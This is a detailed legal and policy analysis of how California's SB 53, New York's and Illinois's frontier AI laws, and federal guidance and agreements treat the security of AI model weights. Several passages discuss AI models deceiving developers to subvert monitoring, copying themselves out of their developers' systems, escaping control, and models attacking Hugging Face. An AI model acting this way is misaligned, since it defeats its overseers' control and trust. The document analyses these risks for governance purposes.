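Whether a statement about weights counts as a statement about catastrophic risk depends on how the law defines that risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The word "storage" suggests that the Legislature had stolen weights in mind, since a stored model mainly endangers people if someone takes it.

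The framework also has to describe how the company approaches "incorporating" national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but the wording does not oblige the company to adopt any particular standard. Few standards deal with model weights specifically, and one that does, the SL5 Task Force's, is a first draft. The framework has to describe how the company uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work, but SB 53 does not require the company to hire any.

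SB 53 gives the state no power to inspect data centres or see frameworks before publication, so the state is most likely to learn of broken security promises from employees. The law protects staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, and an employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

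### Which weights are "unreleased"

Customers can use most leading American models only over the internet, while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. SB 53's security clause covers "unreleased" model weights, but the law does not define the term, so it is unclear whether the clause still covers these weights after the model launches.

On one reading, "unreleased" describes the model, so the clause would protect a model only until customers can use it. The statute offers some support for this reading, because the report that accompanies each new model has to include its "release date", which must mean the day the model becomes available, whether or not anyone can download it.

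The other, better reading is that "unreleased" describes the weights, which remain unreleased as long as nobody outside can download them, however many people use the model. SB 53 defines "model weight" as a term, so the phrase most naturally means model weights that are unreleased. The drafters also defined "deploy" to cover making a model available to others, including offering it for use, but they did not write "undeployed" in the security clause. Finally, the statute requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a thief who copies the weights of a popular commercial model gains as much the day after launch as the day before.

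The question has not come before a court. It matters in practice only if a company's framework limits its security commitments to models that have not launched, because a company that promises to protect all its weights must keep that promise under either reading.

Under the better reading, the clause stops applying once the developer publishes the weights, much like the EU's Commitment 6. An internal "helpful-only" version still counts as unreleased even if the developer has published the weights of the safer version. But SB 53 lacks the Code's exemption for models inferior to a downloadable one, so a large developer has to keep following its framework for an old model until it changes the framework, even if nobody has a reason to steal the model anymore.

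### When a theft counts as a critical safety incident

Frontier developers have to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", which SB 53 limits to four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
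- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A theft of weights that injures nobody does not meet the first description. If a criminal group copied a company's best model and offered it for sale, the company would not have to report the theft unless someone was physically injured as a result.

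The other three descriptions rarely cover the theft of weights. Catastrophic risk requires the model itself to do something, and a model does nothing when a thief copies it. If a frontier model broke in and copied the weights without meaningful human supervision, and the loss exceeded $1 billion, the theft might count as harm from a catastrophic risk, but the same theft by human hackers would not. SB 53 counts intangible property, but it is doubtful that a developer "loses" weights it still has, and a fall in its share price does not count. The training costs that RAND cited for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were all far below $1 billion.

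A model that copies itself out of its developer's systems is more likely to trigger a report, because the fourth description does not require an injury. It does require that the model deceived its developer, so a model that used an open, unmonitored connection might not qualify.

SB 53 also adds a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code, which defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the reporting duty does. Under that definition, the theft of weights counts if it results in death, bodily injury "or damage to, or loss of, property", and the model does not have to be a frontier model. The definition only helps to decide which employees the chapter protects. Courts usually assume that a legislature means something by using different words in the same act, so it would be hard to argue that the reporting duty also covers lost property. An engineer who guards weights may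 therefore have whistleblower protection because of the risk of a costly theft, even though the employer would not have to report that theft.

The duty is weaker still because it may not begin until months after a developer discovers a theft. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that someone has copied its weights. It does not yet have to report the theft to California. On 10 June it learns that a criminal has used the stolen copy to plan an attack that injured someone. Because the theft has now "resulted in" an injury, the developer must report it by 25 June, more than three months after discovering it. A signatory of the EU's Code would have had to report the theft within five days of 1 March.

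A company can keep quiet about a theft of its model weights that causes no harm, but it cannot lie about it. If it found evidence of a theft and then publicly claimed that no one had ever taken its weights, that would probably be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it voluntarily promised in its framework to report thefts, it would have to report them.

### Deadlines, recipients and redactions

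A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The standard report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend it later but does not have to, and SB 53 sets no deadline for a full account of the causes.

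Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. They may cover a model that tries to escape, but a company has no reason to cover theft by outsiders because the summaries concern only the risks of internal use.

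SB 53's transparency measures stop short of full public visibility (CalMatters, 2025). Incident reports, quarterly summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. The Attorney General and the emergency office can share the incident and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security.

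Developers may also redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. In principle, a company could redact most of its section on weight security. The EU regulator receives the framework unredacted, but SB 53 does not require the company to send the full text to anyone, so to see it the state would have to open an investigation and demand it.

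### Penalties and the federal substitute

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The state can impose it for a missing or inadequate document, a false statement, a failure to report an incident or a failure to follow the framework. The maximum is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether ignoring a security commitment for a year would be one violation or many.

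Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Customers, shareholders and people harmed by misuse of a stolen model cannot sue under SB 53, although employees can sue over retaliation. The law leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, which became important in 2026.

California may let developers follow a federal rule in place of its own incident reporting requirements. The emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if it aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal rule need not require any report to California. A developer that declares to the office that it will use the federal rule counts as complying with the state's reporting section as long as it meets the federal standard.

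A designated federal standard can replace only SB 53's section on incidents, so the developer still has to publish and follow its framework, including its description of weight security. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates California law. Because the standard can be a guidance document, the California Attorney General could enforce a voluntary federal document against any company that chose it. The Office of Emergency Services has to withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions for it.

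SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The pre-emption exception would become important if any of the federal attempts to override state AI laws succeeded.

### Enforcement in 2026

No penalty or lawsuit based on SB 53 appears to be public as of December 2026. However, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September over its models' attack on Hugging Face in July, and issued a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company, and adds that the department is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws in general.

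Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office accused the company of testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and of misleading the public, which it called a public nuisance and an unfair or fraudulent business practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since the attack.

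Neither account describes a claim under SB 53, and the statute would be poorly suited to what Bonta wants because it caps penalties at $1 million per violation and does not authorise a court to redesign a developer's testing. General laws against nuisance and deceptive business practices are vaguer, but they can allow much larger remedies. Those laws might also apply after a theft of model weights if the company had overstated its security. The suit has not produced a ruling on whether a court accepts this use of the older laws.

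From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must omit anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. The first reports may be brief, because so few companies qualify as frontier developers that a detailed account of an incident could reveal which one was involved.

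In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed the 2024 bill, asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity protections "throughout the model-development lifecycle". The proposal would require developers to have certain protections, which SB 53 does not, but it was aimed at models that get round their developer's internal controls rather than at foreign intelligence services or criminal gangs.

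Two 2026 California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the people who would audit AI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Newsom had recently signed two bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards, but did not name them or describe what they require. The article also mentions a Newsom executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control. SB 53 as enacted gives no auditor the right to examine how a company protects its weights. Illinois is the state that has clearly created that right.

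### New York and Illinois compared

New York and Illinois both started from California's text. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing a core template, with the same definitions and thresholds. On weight security, they differ in a few words and, in Illinois, in one substantial duty.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
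|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Security wording | Describe how the developer "approaches" securing unreleased weights | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" securing them | Same as California |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining or reasonably believing that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
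| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its security clause is identical to California's, but the surrounding wording differs. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks identical, which is true of the list of subjects but not of this wording. A company that publishes one vague paragraph on weight security could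 satisfy California's wording and still have trouble showing that it has described the matter in detail, as New York requires.

The final version of New York's law is weaker on theft than the one before it. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the earlier text, under which the compromise or release of model weights could count as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The amended act adopts California's definition, which counts a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York kept the shorter deadline, but it now applies to far fewer thefts.

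When the 72-hour deadline applies, it runs from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot delay its report by prolonging its investigation. In the example of the copied weights, a developer that learned of the injury on 10 June would have to report it by 13 June to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. A company that instead reports under an approved federal rule must send New York a copy of each report, which California does not require.

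The new office can make rules to implement the act, and it may consider extra reporting or publication requirements, including a duty for developers to send it their frameworks. It could so ask for more information about weight security than California receives. The act does not clearly authorise the office to prescribe security controls, and a developer would probably challenge a rule prescribing them.

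Illinois went further in one respect, by requiring independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state with such a requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's security clause and its definition of an incident, including the requirement of death or bodily injury. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours. The duty to publish a framework, and with it the security clause, does not begin until 1 January 2028.

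From the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted framework. The developer can protect this information by restricting note-taking and copying or requiring the auditor to read it on the premises.

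The auditor's report covers whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and a detailed assessment of internal controls. The auditor also checks whether the company has followed its own framework, including anything it promised there about its weights. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and it also sends the redacted copy to the state. The act gives the state no right to demand the unredacted version, but the drafters expected that it might obtain one, since they exempted such copies from freedom-of-information requests.

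The audit gives an outsider a regular look at whether a developer does what it claims, which California leaves to whistleblowers and investigations. The requirement is also firmer than the EU's Code, under which a company that considers its own experts adequate may not need an outside security review. Skipping the audit or breaking the framework can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

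But the auditor measures the company against its own framework. A company that promises only basic protections and provides them can receive a clean report even if a competent criminal group could steal its model weights. The act requires the auditor to have access to experts in frontier model safety but does not mention cybersecurity expertise, which is needed to test a data centre's defences. An auditor could check a security team's written records without ever trying to break in. Specific, demanding targets also give auditors more to find fault with, so some developers may make their frameworks less precise before the first audits in 2028.

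## United States national security guidance and federal contract rules

No federal law specifically requires American developers to protect their model weights. Federal security guidance is voluntary, and the security terms in federal contracts bind only companies that sell to the government. In January 2025 the government also issued an export control rule that would have covered leading developers whether or not they had a government contract, but it dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

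| Instrument | Date | Whom it binds | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA information sheets on AI | From April 2024 | Nobody directly | Nothing, unless a contract turns the advice into a condition |
| Export rule on model weights | January 2025, dropped in May 2025 | Would have bound companies that sent the weights of the largest closed models abroad | Nothing now; breaches of export law can bring fines and prison |
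| Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act | December 2025 | The Pentagon, which has to write security rules for its AI contractors | Nothing for contractors until the rules reach their contracts; after that, lost business |
| Executive Order 14409 and the memorandum NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Federal agencies | Companies can decline to take part; contractors that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies can lose their contracts |
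| NIST draft on AI data centres | July 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Six companies, by promise only | Criticism |

### The NSA's advice on guarding weights

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), an information sheet from the National Security Agency (NSA), deals more directly with weights than any other federal document. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and helps defend the government's most sensitive computer systems. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which opened in September 2023, wrote the sheet with the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

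The sheet is for organisations that run AI models made by someone else, on their own premises or in a private cloud. When it was released, the NSA (2024) named the intended readers as defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, the government systems that handle intelligence, military command and similar work. The agency said the advice also suits anyone who runs AI in a high-threat, high-value setting. The sheet does not cover organisations that only use a model over the internet, which have no weights to guard.

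The agencies call weights a particularly critical component because they embody the computing power, data and techniques used to build the model. Their main advice on protecting weights follows.

- Only a small set of privileged users can reach the weights, and two of them have to act together, so that nobody can read or copy the file alone.
- The organisation encrypts stored weights and keeps the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes them available only when needed. It keeps archived copies of each version away from their keys.
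- The weights sit in a protected vault or in a separate, highly restricted part of the network.
- The software that uses the weights returns only the data a task needs, which makes it harder for an attacker to work backwards from the outputs.
- Where feasible, the organisation switches off hardware connections it does not need and guards against eavesdropping on what the machines give off, such as radio signals.

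The two-person rule is the strictest of these measures, because a criminal group using bribery would have to corrupt two people. The advice on eavesdropping is aimed at spies, since few criminals have the equipment to eavesdrop.

In other respects, the advice falls short of the measures RAND lists for defending against state attackers. The agencies recommend encrypting weights in storage and in transit, but they do not recommend confidential computing or a limit on how fast data can leave. They also suggest that an organisation could store the weights in a hardware security module. These devices are built to hold small encryption keys, so this is realistic only for very small models.

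The agencies do not specify an attacker either. They ask each reader to apply the advice according to its own "threat profile", and they qualify much of it with wording such as "consider" and "as feasible". Two organisations could both follow the sheet and end up with very different security.

### When a developer follows advice written for deployers

Most of this advice suits developers as well as deployers, but some of it is harder for developers to apply. A deployer's model changes only when a new version arrives, but a developer's software frequently saves new copies of the weights during training so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. Two people cannot approve every save, so the developer has to apply the two-person rule elsewhere, for example to staff requests to copy the weights or to changes in the software that reads them.

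Limiting access to the weights also disrupts a developer's work more than a deployer's. A deployer can limit access to a few administrators, and everyone else can use the model without touching the weights. A developer's researchers retrain models, compare versions and study their internal workings every day. If only a handful of people could reach the weights, this work would slow down, so the developer would have to build tools that let researchers run and adjust a model without being able to copy it.

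Encryption in storage protects a developer less than it protects an organisation that runs a model occasionally. A long training run keeps the weights decrypted in the memory of thousands of chips for weeks, and a popular model stays loaded on servers continuously. An intruder who controls one of those servers can read the weights there without the encryption keys. The sheet's omission of confidential computing is therefore more serious for developers.

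The agencies recommend hiring outside experts to audit and attack systems that are "ready-to-deploy". That is early enough for a deployer, whose main danger begins later, but it may be months too late for a developer, because a rival gains most from stealing a model that nobody else can use yet. The agencies also tell deployers to require the model's developer to provide a threat model, which describes the likely attacks, but a developer that writes one for its own use has no customer to reject it as inadequate.

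The agencies refer readers to an earlier international document, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, for questions about design and development. A developer that relied only on the 2024 sheet would therefore be using it for a purpose the agencies did not intend, and a regulator or court would have reason to give little weight to the developer's claim to follow NSA guidance.

The sheet applies directly to frontier weights when a developer lets someone else hold a copy. If a government agency installs a commercial model on its own closed network, the agency is the deployer, and the safety of the developer's weights depends on the agency's defences. The sheet advises organisations to consider security requirements when they draw up contracts for AI products. A developer could likewise make a customer's compliance with the sheet a condition of receiving the weights.

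### Guidance against theft by states

Congress has since passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces, which was enacted on 18 December 2025. Section 6601, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), requires the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI technologies from theft by "nation-state adversaries". The director must identify the parts of AI development that would help an adversary catch up if it gained access to them, and strategies for detecting such attacks and recovering from them. Section 6601 assumes an attack by a state, whereas the EU's Code leaves each signatory to decide whether it expects one.

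Section 6601 does not mention model weights, although they belong on any sensible list of what would help a rival. According to FedScoop, a bill for an NSA "AI Security Playbook" named both weights and insider threats. Section 6601 sets no deadline, and it lets the director choose which companies and researchers receive the guidance and whether to classify it.

Classifying some of the guidance makes sense, because a detailed account of how foreign intelligence services break in would also reveal what the NSA knows about them. But security staff without a clearance could not read classified guidance, and customers and courts could not use it to judge a developer. A public version that described the expected attackers and the main controls would avoid both problems. No guidance under the section appears to be public.

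The sheets that the NSA has released since 2024 cover related subjects. The May 2025 sheet, described in HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices*, is about protecting the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems. It doesn't give advice on preventing theft, but it matters for weights because someone who tampers with the training data can change what a model learns without reaching the weights. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the NSA released guidance in March 2026 on suppliers of models, software, hardware and outside services. This guidance partly covers a subject that the Code's Appendix 4 leaves out. In April 2026 the NSA (2026) joined an Australian-led sheet on AI agents.

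### NIST's draft on AI data centres

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, has begun work on the security of data centres where model weights are kept. In July 2026 it published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a joint project of its computing laboratory and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with AI companies on testing and security. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The public could comment until 25 September.

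Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidelines, and look for threats that are new or more serious in AI data centres. Several of these could expose model weights.

- Data centres often share chips among customers. A chip that does not clear its memory after one customer's job may leave remnants that the next customer can read.
- A small management processor on each server lets administrators control the machine remotely. It works beneath the operating system, so an intruder who takes it over can get round the security software running above it.
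- Companies that train one model across several sites depend on long-distance links, where attackers can intercept the traffic.
- AI agents act on their own with access that the company has given them. Guo and Tomlinson therefore count them as insiders, as the EU's Code does.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend chips that verify a server's software before it starts, confidential computing, and "zero trust", in which the system checks every request, even those from inside the network. They also recommend having a person approve critical steps, such as putting a new model into service, and logging customers' queries to spot distillation. They mention limits on the speed of incoming and outgoing data only as something high-security data centres can add.

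This goes further than the NSA's 2024 advice on confidential computing. But the draft does not rank attackers, define security levels or set a minimum that a data centre must meet, so a company could not use it to show that its weights are safe from a criminal group, let alone a state. Guo and Tomlinson describe their recommendations as basic and acknowledge that established standards for securing AI data centres are lacking. They also leave the building, the power and cooling systems, the suppliers and the staff to a parallel project. Without the section on staff, a framework would not protect against recruits planted by a state.

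Others have been pressing for standards that would protect against theft by nation-states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from February, treats the data centres that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value and because the likely thieves include capable states and sophisticated insiders. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) included a talk by a speaker from SL5 on adapting ICD 705 to frontier data centres. ICD 705 is the intelligence agencies' directive for the sealed rooms where staff handle their most sensitive secrets. A talk does not commit NIST to anything, but it introduces the people writing the guidelines to a design for stopping spies.

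NIST's publications are voluntary for private companies, but agencies often make them binding by writing them into contracts. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* says the Pentagon will probably consider NIST's AI guidance, including another draft, the Cyber AI Profile, when it writes the security rules that Congress has ordered for AI contractors.

### Security rules for the Pentagon's AI contractors

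Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The Pentagon must then require contractors to follow the framework by amending its procurement regulations or taking similar action. In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the provision an important first.

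The section names model weights and also covers source code, training data, evaluation software and "details of any methods and algorithms" behind a system. It therefore protects training techniques, which the Code's Appendix 4 largely leaves out. It applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under an agreement with the Pentagon, so both the developer and a cloud company that keeps a copy of the weights would have duties.

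Congress also requires the framework to give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems. The government protects those systems against foreign intelligence services, so the top tier should defend against states, a stronger threat than the outside attacker the Code sets as its minimum. The Pentagon decides which models belong in the top tier and how similar their protection must be.

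Section 1513 covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires. If a developer sells the Pentagon a commercial model, the framework probably also applies to the developer's own copies, because the definition includes all components involved in developing the system. A stronger model that the developer uses only internally is not covered unless the Pentagon acquires it too. The Cipher Brief considers these internal models China's main target, so the section could leave the most attractive weights with the least protection.

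The framework must address insider threats, but the text refers to the Pentagon's own workforce and does not mention its contractors' staff, who have much easier access to weights. The separate requirement to deal with theft could cover contractors' staff. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefits, which gives companies a legal basis for resisting expensive measures such as a network with no outside connection.

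A status report was due to Congress within 180 days, on 16 June 2026, but the section sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. In July, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the reporting date had passed. Neither a framework nor a draft contract rule appears to be public. The neighbouring provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a cybersecurity policy for the Pentagon's AI systems within the same 180 days and a report on threats and security measures by 31 August 2026. That report must describe current practices and identify gaps, according to another Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

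As far as possible, the Pentagon has to build the framework on existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, contractors prove that they protect sensitive but unclassified defence information. The certification has three levels, and checks range from self-assessment to assessment by the government. A company without the required level cannot win the contract, and one that falsely claims to comply risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses.

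For a developer with large defence contracts, these consequences could be far more costly than SB 53's penalties. A government assessor could also inspect the company's defences, which California has no power to do. But a developer can avoid both by not selling to the Pentagon. Developers may also have years to prepare, since the Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019 and began putting it into contracts in November 2025. At that pace, security terms for model weights would not appear in contracts until the early 2030s.

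In the meantime, defence contractors follow an older standard clause that requires them to protect controlled defence information on their own systems and to report cyber incidents that affect it within 72 hours. The weights of an ordinary commercial model would not usually count as such information because the developer made them for its own business. A version retrained on sensitive military data might count, and the contractor could then have to report its theft to the Pentagon even if nobody was hurt.

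### The export rule on weights

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration turned to export controls, which do not depend on contracts. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion mostly concerned AI chips, but it also covered model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations, about the threshold that SB 53 later adopted. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the leading published ones, much as under the Code.

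The rule's exceptions let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries hold these weights in many foreign data centres without a licence, provided that they met its security requirements. This gave companies a strong commercial reason to protect weights, because where they could run a model depended on how well they guarded it. Breaking export law can also lead to large fines, and to prison if the breach is wilful.

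The rule left a large security gap. Weights that stayed in the United States needed no export licence, so a developer that kept all its copies in American data centres would have had no new duty to guard them, even though a foreign spy could have stolen them there.

Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with countries it placed in a lower tier. No later federal rule appears to have replaced the rule's conditions on model weights.

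### Cooperation with developers since June 2026

The Trump administration has sought agreements with developers instead. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) ordered agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the NSA's director uses to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

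That access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements appear to protect the developer's model while officials are using it, but they do not oblige the developer to guard its own copies. The order also bars using this part to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so a company that does not take part breaks no rule.

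The framework was due by 1 August 2026. On 9 September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy group, wrote to the president, urged him to publish it and described the process as confidential. Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell how carefully officials would handle a model that a developer lends them. Every such arrangement gives more people and machines access to an unreleased model. The same concern applies to CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover pre-release evaluations and research on AI security (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

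The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This could help after a theft by an American criminal, but prosecutors can rarely reach an intelligence officer working abroad.

Three days after the order, the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security. It gave agencies until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. This is more modest than the description in Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), which said the memorandum directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

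The help on offer may include:

- intelligence about threats
- joint simulated attacks on AI systems
- assistance with vetting staff
- joint research on security that companies cannot carry out alone
- better physical and digital protection for data centres.

These are close to the gaps that developers cannot easily fill themselves, including staff vetting, which concerns the SL5 Task Force. The memorandum does not specify how much help any company would get, and all of it depends on available funds. But if agencies provide it, a developer could gain more protection against nation-state attackers from this voluntary programme than from any of the US state laws.

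Agencies have firmer duties. Within the same 120 days, they had to draft baseline security practices for the AI that national security agencies use, for review before publication. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. Those policies include rigorous measures to keep AI systems confidential, so a contractor that repeatedly neglected security could lose its government work.

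The drafters seem to have been more worried that a company could disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on. The same policy section states that no company should be able to do this without the government's knowledge and approval. The government could guarantee this by running its own copy of the weights, but that would create another copy to guard, and the agency holding it would be the kind of deployer that the NSA had in mind in 2024.

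### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and reports that the agreement is not legally enforceable.

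Each signatory promises to monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does not mention model weights, theft or foreign intelligence services.

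"Cybersecurity" appears in a list with biological and chemical threats, as one of the areas in which companies monitor what their models can do. It refers to a model's skill at hacking, not the strength of the company's own defences. The signatories come closest to addressing weight security when they promise to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This would cover a model that broke into its developer's storage to copy itself out, but not a person who broke in to copy the model.

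The outside audits could cover weight security if a company included it among the controls to be audited, but the Accord does not require this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore largely decide what its auditor examines. An Illinois audit, by contrast, must cover the company's framework, including its section on weights.

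The Accord that Trump and six AI companies signed creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as asking companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment, although one that falsely claimed to follow it might be sued for deceiving the public. The quoted text contains no standard for reporting incidents, so the Accord could not serve as the federal substitute that SB 53 allows for California's reporting rules.

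The heads of Microsoft and AMD, and Amazon's founder, attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon run large cloud data centres that host other companies' models, so even a promise on weight security would not have bound the operators of some of the data centres where weights are stored. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law. If Congress enacted the Accord's present wording, developers would be legally required to monitor their models and hire auditors, but federal law would still not require them to protect the weights from theft.

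## Anthropic's pledges on weight security

Anthropic signed the White House Accord, but its detailed promises about weights are in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy first published in September 2023 and revised eight times by July 2026. The early versions relied on what Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including protection against theft of the weights. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay whose author worked with METR on the original idea, explains that a company that has publicly called it unsafe to train a model without certain protections will try hard to have them ready. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not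 put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

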